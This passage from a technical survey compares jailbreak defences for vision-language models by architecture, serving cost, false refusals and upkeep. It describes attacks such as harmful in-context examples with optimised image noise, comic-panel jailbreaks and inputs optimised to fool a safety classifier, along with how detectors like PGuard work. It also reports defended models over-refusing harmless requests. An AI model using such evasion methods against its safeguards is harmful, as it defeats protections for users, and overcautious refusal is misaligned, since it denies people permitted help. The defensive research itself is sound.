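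There is more evidence for defences that work from outside the model. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as trained on several kinds of data together, and Google describes the Gemini models the same way. The thirteen defences that Jia and colleagues ran on GPT-4o therefore count as tests on a jointly trained model.

DeepSeek's Janus-Pro both answers questions about images and generates new ones. It uses one encoder for images it interprets and another for images it produces. When it answers a question about an image, it works much like LLaVA, so the same defences should apply.

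ShieldLM and MLLM-Protector check written answers, so they would miss harmful images that a model generates. HiddenDetect checks the middle layers for signs of words like "sorry", and it is unclear whether these would appear when the model is about to produce image tokens. An operator of an image-generating model would need a classifier such as LlavaGuard on the output as well as the input.

### Mixture-of-experts decoders

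In a mixture-of-experts decoder, many layers contain several feed-forward networks, called experts. A small router sends each token to a few of them, so the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters. This design changes the decoder, not the connector, so it can be combined with any of the other architectures. Llama 4 combines it with joint training.

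Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested defences on two such models in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. Their attack fills the prompt with eight examples in which harmful requests get harmful answers, and adds optimised noise to the images. Their own defence uses a small CLIP-based classifier to estimate how dangerous an input is. The system passes low-scoring inputs unchanged, refuses high-scoring ones, and for those in between inserts five harmless examples just before the request to counteract the harmful ones.

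These are attack success rates in per cent, with an ordinary (dense) Qwen model for comparison:

| Model | Decoder | No defence | AdaShield | ECSO | Inserted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Dense | 57.7 | 36.4 | 31.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Experts | 51.9 | 34.7 | 29.3 | 24.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | Experts | 51.3 | 34.2 | 29.5 | 24.5 |

On each of the three models, AdaShield removed about a third of the successful attacks, ECSO a little under half and the new defence slightly more than half. Nothing in these results suggests that using a mixture of experts changes how a model responds to a defence in the prompt. The new defence is easy to transfer between models, because Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier and thresholds for all of them. It isn't training-free, because they trained the classifier on 1,040 examples and learned the thresholds by gradient descent.

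The classifier is also the weak point. When attackers optimised their inputs to lower its score, the attack success rate rose to 46.4% on the mixture-of-experts Qwen model and 47.3% on Kimi-VL, not far below the rates with no defence. A classifier made more robust to such attacks lowered these rates to 39.8% and 40.5%.

We can only infer how defences would behave inside a mixture-of-experts decoder. The residual stream still holds one vector per token, so subtracting a direction is no harder to program than in a dense decoder. But the router uses that vector to choose experts, so a small change could send a token to different experts in later layers. The effect might then grow less smoothly with the strength setting than it did in LLaVA. An operator should test several strengths and check accuracy on ordinary tasks at each one. A developer who fine-tunes the model must also decide whether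 to train the experts, the router or only the attention layers.

### What a closed interface allows

Access restricts the customer of a closed model far more than architecture does. The customer can add instructions, alter or caption an image before sending it, and check requests and answers. They can't read hidden states or edit visual tokens, and they can change weights only if the provider sells fine-tuning. The same limits apply to someone who rents an open model through a hosted interface. The defences still available don't depend on how the model receives images.

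GuardAlign's attention change needs access to the model's internals, so Zhu and colleagues tested only the patch-blanking half on closed models. On MM-SafetyBench, the safety score rose from 7.15 to 7.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6.97 to 7.06 for GPT-4V. On SPA-VL, the gains were 0.05 and 0.21, respectively. If these scores use the same 10-point scale as the InternVL2.5 tests, the two closed models started at about the same level as the InternVL models and gained much less on MM-SafetyBench.

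The missing attention change is one possible reason. Another is that a closed model's "undefended" score already reflects any filters its provider runs, which may catch the same images. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest gains could also be due to chance.

Customers of newer closed models could still benefit from adding their own defences. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of harmful examples in the prompt from none to twelve, the success rate of their image attacks rose from 15.8% to 52.2% on GPT-5.4 and from 19.7% to 55.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. They had optimised the image noise on MiniGPT-4, an open model, because they couldn't compute gradients on the closed ones. Their defence only reads the input and adds examples to it, so a customer could use it with a closed model, but they tested it only on open models.

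The provider of a closed model can monitor its hidden states, steer them or retrain the model, within the limits of its architecture, just as someone running an open model can. Outside researchers can measure only the combined effect of the provider's defences. If a closed model refuses a FigStep image, they can't tell whether the refusal came from training, a filter or a change to the hidden states.

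### Which defences fit which systems

In the table below, "tested" means that at least one of the studies discussed so far ran a defence of that class on that kind of system, whether or not it helped. "Possible" means that such a defence could be run but none of those studies tested it. Both "possible" and "impossible" are judgements based on how the systems work. "Off-topic" marks tests that used off-topic questions instead of harmful ones. The tests listed under joint training used closed models, not Llama 4 or Janus-Pro.

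| Class of defence | Visual tokens in sequence | Query tokens | Cross-attention | Joint training | Mixture of experts | Closed model: customer | Closed model: provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction | Tested | Tested (off-topic) | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Filter, caption or altered image | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
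| Adjusted word scores (CoCA) | Tested | Possible | Tested | Possible | Possible | Impossible, unless the interface exposes the scores | Possible |
| More attention to a safety prefix | Tested | Possible | Tested | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Reading or shifting hidden states | Tested | Tested (off-topic) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Editing visual tokens (RAI, DTR) | Tested | Possible | Impossible as designed | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Possible, except with cross-attention |
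| Fine-tuning | Tested | Tested (off-topic) | Tested | Possible | Possible | Impossible, unless sold as a service | Possible |

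## Serving cost, false refusals and upkeep

An operator who has a model's weights can install almost any of these defences, but their running costs vary widely. Some only lengthen the prompt, while others have the model generate every answer several times.

### Work added to each request

A model first processes the whole prompt, including visual tokens, in one pass, then generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass for each token. A 300-token answer takes about 300 sequential passes, so extra output tokens usually delay the response much more than extra prompt tokens.

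The table shows what each defence adds to an ordinary request that it doesn't flag:

| Defence | Extra work | Extra models to keep loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction (AdaShield-S) | A longer prompt | None |
| Stored vector, fixed length | One subtraction at one layer | None |
| Stored vector, length set for each prompt | The subtraction and a text-only pass | None |
| CoCA | A second set of scores for every word | None |
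| ECSO | A short check of the finished answer | None |
| ShiftDC | A caption and a pass over the captioned request | None |
| JailGuard | Eight answers to altered copies | None |
| CIDER | 350 denoising steps | A diffusion model and two encoders |
| ETA | A score for the image and one for the answer | CLIP and a reward model |
| Separate guard | A run on the request, the answer or both | The guard |

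Suppose a normal answer has 300 tokens, a caption has 60 and a yes-or-no verdict has 5. With ShiftDC, the model writes a caption and an answer, which total 360 tokens. With ECSO, it writes 305 tokens if the answer passes the self-check and 665 if it fails, because it then writes a caption and a second answer. Even if ECSO wrongly flagged 4.6% of ordinary questions, the highest rate Gou and colleagues found, the average would be about 322 tokens, or 7% more than with no defence.

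JailGuard needs 2,400 tokens for its eight copies of the request before it can decide whether to block it. With enough spare hardware, the copies can run in parallel, so response time may increase proportionally less than the operator's serving costs.

Checking finished answers also adds a delay that these totals leave out. Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it, but a service that checks the finished answer first can't show any of it until the model has finished writing.

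*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how 11 defences affected response time and energy use in text-only models. SmoothLLM, which resembles JailGuard in running the model on several altered copies of a prompt, caused the largest increases. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised both measures to more than five times their original levels. Both rose with the number of tokens the model generated. Vision-language models probably follow the same pattern, with extra time and energy needed to process the visual tokens again for each copy.

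A defence that needs little computing can still make a model less accurate. In the same tests, PriorityGoal, a prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, hardly raised energy use but cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81% to 8%. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 55% to 48%.

Subtracting a stored vector is among the options that add the least compute, although the amount depends on how the operator sets the vector's length. Yin and colleagues set it separately for each prompt, which by their count takes one extra pass through the model without the image. Their formula also seems to require a pass with a benign image, because it uses the shift that such an image would cause. Using the average length from calibration avoids both passes. They apparently tested refusals with the per-prompt length and ordinary accuracy with the average length,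 so the average length's effect on refusals is unknown.

### PGuard, a detector inside the model

A separate guard repeats much of the protected model's work, since both have to process the same request. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, describe a way to avoid this. PGuard, which Alibaba developed with university researchers, is a small trained detector that reads the hidden states of a frozen model as it runs. It works in four steps:

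1. It copies each token's hidden state at three chosen layers, without changing the originals.
2. It gives each layer a score and combines the three states into a weighted average.
3. It adds information from earlier tokens.
4. Small classifiers estimate the probability of each of 29 kinds of harm. If any probability passes its threshold, PGuard flags the request or answer.

The weights in the second step come from this formula:

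weight of a layer = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the three layers

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The scores depend on the hidden states, so PGuard can weight the layers differently for different tokens.

There are three versions of the third step. The simplest skips it and judges every token alone. Another passes a summary from token to token through a small recurrent network. The default version keeps several running averages of the hidden states:

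new average = α × current hidden state + (1 − α) × old average

When α is 0.1, the current token contributes a tenth of the new average. PGuard keeps averages with different values of α, so some mostly reflect the last few tokens and others reflect a longer stretch of text.

PGuard checks the request before the model answers, then checks the answer as the model writes it. In the main tests, it calculated a score every ten tokens. The operator decides whether a flag should stop the answer, change it or only create a report. Of the harmful answers PGuard detected in a separate analysis that scored every token, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text, early enough to stop most of the answer.

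Lin and colleagues trained the detector on 228,592 text examples and 98,247 examples with images, so it is not training-free. It is image-aware because the picture affects the hidden states, and model-specific because it is trained on one model's hidden states.

They compared detectors by their F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags:

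F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with 60% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.69. These are the scores on requests with images, for the default version of PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test set | PGuard | HiddenDetect | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | 0.763 | 0.215 | 0.129 |
| UnsafeBench | 0.516 | 0.234 | 0.326 |
| SPA-VL | 0.797 | 0.658 | 0.535 |
| HoliSafe | 0.711 | 0.649 | 0.337 |
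| VLGuard | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.650 |
| BeaverTails-V | 0.798 | 0.845 | 0.426 |
| FigStep | 0.857 | 0.927 | 0.779 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.682 | 0.779 | 0.608 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.638 | 0.474 |

Two thirds of PGuard's lead over HiddenDetect comes from VLSBench, which pairs harmful images with harmless text. HiddenDetect did better on three benchmarks, including FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and it needs no training.

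The detectors also ran on different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the detector. HiddenDetect ran on LLaVA-1.6-7B, an older model than Qwen3.5-9B, which may explain part of the gap. PGuard's simplest version averaged 0.635 on Qwen3.5-9B, slightly below HiddenDetect, and 0.798 on the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. PGuard's training data also included examples from SPA-VL, one of the test sets.

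### What PGuard adds to the bill

Lin and colleagues measured serving cost on fully loaded GPUs, relative to running the protected model alone. A second large guard raised serving cost to as much as 2.7 times the baseline. Earlier detectors that read the model's own states added 4% to 18%, and PGuard added 1.9% on image inputs. They report the 1.9% alongside an F1 of 0.797, so it seems to come from a different configuration than the one that scored 0.741.

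The 2.7 ratio is a worst case. It should be lower if the guard is much smaller than the protected model or gives a short verdict without writing out its reasoning.

In tests on three Qwen3.5 models, PGuard increased the wait for the first token by at most 3.56% and the wait for each later token by at most 3.07%. The prompts were 2,048 to 8,192 tokens long, and the answers were 512 tokens.

Those figures depend on careful engineering. The default version initially cut the number of tokens served per second by 4.6% to 5.3%, and optimising the software reduced the loss to 1.5% to 2.0%. Much of the saving came from calculating risk scores only at every tenth token, while still updating the running averages at every token. An operator who adds a similar detector with unoptimised code should expect a larger slowdown.

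Defences that work inside the model also need less memory than a separate guard model. PGuard's weights take 0.03 to 0.41 GiB on each GPU, although the default version needs up to 2.7 GiB more as temporary working space. A separate guard with 8 billion parameters needs about 15 GiB for its weights alone, at two bytes per parameter. A single stored vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes.

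The cost comparison leaves out GradSafe, a detector that calculates gradients for each request, because ordinary serving software doesn't compute them. Dynamic Token Reweighting also needs gradients.

### Checking flagged answers twice

PGuard can also serve as the first stage of a two-stage system, where it checks everything and a slower guard reviews only what PGuard flags. Lin and colleagues' second stage was YuFeng-XGuard, a separate model that reasons about a case before classifying it.

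PGuard flagged 0.215% of answers to Alpaca, a set of harmless text requests. At that rate, the second guard, which checks only flagged answers, would run 2,150 times per million answers instead of a million times. It dismissed most of the flags, leaving 0.056% of the answers blocked, or 560 per million, though this figure is based on only 16 blocked answers.

The approximate cost is easy to work out:

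extra cost = cost of first stage + share flagged × cost of second guard

If PGuard adds 1.9% overhead and the second-stage guard adds 170%, the top of the range, the total is 1.9% + 0.00215 × 170%, or about 2.3%. This estimate combines figures from different tests, and a service under attack would send more answers to the second stage. Even if PGuard flagged 1% of traffic, the total overhead would be only 3.6%.

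The second guard can't catch harmful answers that PGuard misses, because it never receives them. In a test with jailbreak prompts, PGuard caught 86.4% of harmful answers, and adding the second guard left that figure unchanged. The other 13.6% would still reach users. The operator could lower PGuard's thresholds to catch more of them, but the second guard would then have more false alarms to filter out.

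The second guard raised precision on answers from 95% to 100%. However, the reported percentages are consistent with a test that had as few as 22 harmful answers, of which PGuard caught 19. If the test was that small, the second guard removed only one false alarm among the answers and one among the requests.

The rate for harmless traffic also comes from text alone. The three versions of PGuard for Qwen3.5-9B flagged an average of 0.07% to 0.18% of answers to harmless requests with images, which suggests that a two-stage system would take about as little compute with images as with text.

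### Refusals of harmless requests

Prompt-based defences need little extra compute, but they can make a model much less useful. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) tested this with three-panel comics. The last panel contains a request, and the prompt tells the model to continue the story. They created up to five comics for each of 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on equally sensitive topics.

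They then added AdaShield or Attack-as-Defense, which combines a safety prompt with small changes to the image. Both stopped many attacks but made most models refuse far more harmless requests. They report that this refusal rate rose by more than 80% on several models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They must mean percentage points, because two of the five models they list refused no harmless requests without a defence, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. AdaShield generally caused more refusals than Attack-as-Defense.

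Tan and colleagues count a request as refused if the model refuses any of its comics, so an increase of 80 points does not mean that users would have another four in five of their messages refused. If a model refused 30% of comics at random, a request with five comics would have an 83% chance of being counted as refused. Some refusals were still absurd. Several smaller models with these defences replied "I am sorry." to a comic about how to introduce yourself.

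Tan and colleagues also tested self-reflection, in which the model judges whether its first answer was harmful and then rewrites it. On most models this caused few extra refusals but also stopped fewer attacks. They give exact figures for three models, again counting a request if any of its comics succeeded or met a refusal:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded: no defence | With self-reflection | Harmless requests refused: no defence | With self-reflection |
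|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.0% | 13.5% | 0% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 86.0% | 54.0% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.0% | 68.0% | 6% | 6% |

Self-reflection was therefore not gentle on every model. It stopped the most attacks on Gemma, where it also caused the most false refusals.

Guo and colleagues had found the same problem in models from 2023 and 2024 and called it over-prudence. They asked defended models to describe harmless photographs and to answer MM-SafetyBench questions with the harmful content removed. Models defended with AdaShield-S or VLGuard fine-tuning often refused both. Some of the rewritten questions made little sense without their original images, so refusing them could be reasonable, but refusing to describe a harmless photograph is harder to justify.

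### Does a separate detector avoid the problem?

Guo and colleagues addressed over-prudence with LLM-Pipeline, which puts the safety decision in a separate detector. They compared it with VLGuard fine-tuning on two LLaVA-1.5 models, using GPT-4o to rate the helpfulness of answers to harmless questions. The fine-tuned models became clearly less helpful, even though they had trained on the same data set. LLM-Pipeline balanced helpfulness and safety better. One likely reason is that the protected model stays unchanged, so any request that passes the detector gets the usual answer.

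Zhang and colleagues' results for text models partly support this. On XSTest's safe prompts, Mistral-7B fully refused 0.4% without a defence, 0.8% with Llama Guard checking its answers, and 80.8% with Self-Defend, which adds a safety check before the model answers. But Llama Guard also gave little protection, lowering the share of unsafe prompts that the model accepted from 28.0% to 25.5%, while Self-Defend lowered it to 1.0%.

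A separate detector can also flag harmless requests. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmless images with wording common in jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in the picture. The 15 models tested as guards wrongly flagged an average of 46% of these combinations, ranging from 2% for OmniGuard-3B to 89% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37%, although it correctly passed 98% of the ordinary image questions in MME.

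Some guards seem to have learned to recognise the wording of known attacks. MultiGuard caught every attack from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench but also flagged 84% of the harmless imitations. When Wang and colleagues replaced the content of image inputs with meaningless placeholders, it still flagged 79%. OmniGuard-3B had very few false alarms but caught only 38% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks.

These rates don't predict how often a guard would interrupt ordinary users, whose requests rarely resemble those in jailbreak data sets. PGuard's rates varied widely with the choice of harmless requests. Its three Qwen3.5-9B versions flagged 0.11% to 0.60% of everyday requests with images, but 14% to 16% of harmless text requests that sound risky, taken from the XSTest and OR-Bench data sets.

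LLM-Pipeline's text-only detector might let these harmless imitations through, but only because it never receives the image. For the same reason, it missed most of the real attacks that used this wording.

### Judging harmless but sensitive answers

Researchers usually rely on automatic judges to decide whether an answer is harmful, and these judges make more mistakes when the request is harmless. Tan and colleagues had two people label each of 2,869 answers, with a third to settle disagreements. They then compared the labels with the majority vote of three automatic judges, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and BeaverDam-7B:

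| Type of request | Harmless answers judged harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Harmless but sensitive | 23.4% | 42.2% |

The judges are less reliable on harmless requests than the second row suggests, because harmful answers to these requests are rare. Human annotators found 45 harmful answers among 1,435 (3.1%), while the judges flagged 352. The judges missed 42.2% of the 45 and caught about 26, so roughly 93% of their flags were wrong.

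The mistakes often involved sensitive words. The judges flagged an answer that recommended privacy settings for an adult website, although the annotators considered the answer harmless. The judges also missed an answer that encouraged people to join the Tide Pod Challenge, in which people bite into laundry detergent capsules.

Such errors can make an overcautious defence look effective. If a defence refused all 1,435 requests, the judged rate of harm would fall from 24.5% to zero, although only 3.1% of the answers were harmful without the defence. A researcher who reported only the judges' scores would count hundreds of harmless answers as harm prevented.

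The exact error rates are uncertain because the sample contains only ten harmless requests, repeated across models and types of prompt. The choice of judge also matters greatly. On these requests, HarmBench wrongly flagged 43.7% of harmless answers, while BeaverDam-7B wrongly flagged 8.9% but missed about half of the harmful answers.

Searching answers for refusal phrases is not a dependable way to compare defences. Guo and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well this method agreed with Llama Guard's verdicts on the same answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and most values were close to zero or negative. An operator comparing defences on sensitive subjects should therefore have people read at least a sample of the answers.

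### Upkeep when the base model changes

When the protected model changes, the operator only has to retest fixed prompts and separate guards, but has to recalculate a stored vector. For each combination of model and layer, Yin and colleagues ran 50 to 97 calibration prompts, once with a benign image and once without. These 100 to 194 passes finished within minutes on one GPU. The prompts were harmful requests that the model had refused as text, so an operator following their method would need a collection of such requests.

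The few minutes cover only computing the vector, and the operator also has to generate and score answers to choose a layer and strength. Testing three layers at three strengths, with 60 attacks and 190 ordinary questions for each combination, would take 2,250 answers. This is still a modest job, and a script can do most of it. Yin and colleagues warn that new languages, subjects or image styles may also shift the direction, so the vector could need recalibrating even when the model stays the same.

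PGuard requires much more work. For each new model, even one from the same family, the developer runs a short round of training to find the most useful layers and then trains the detector. The chosen layers were 20, 24 and 28 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the default version for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses 32, 36 and 40. Each detector also has its own 116 thresholds to recalibrate, because each of the 29 kinds of harm has separate thresholds for requests and answers, and for inputs with and without images.

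Training data may be a bigger obstacle. Lin and colleagues plan to release their trained detectors, which would help anyone using the same Qwen models. Someone with a different model would need a comparable set of examples, and nearly half of the examples Lin and colleagues used came from Alibaba's own annotated data. The team built PGuard for SGLang, a program for serving models to many users, and is still adapting it to vLLM, a widely used alternative.

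Whether the retraining is worthwhile depends mostly on traffic. If a service keeps 1,000 GPUs busy, a separate guard with the highest measured overhead would need about 1,700 more GPUs, while PGuard would need about 19. A service that runs on one GPU and changes its model every few months might never save enough to cover the cost of training a new detector.
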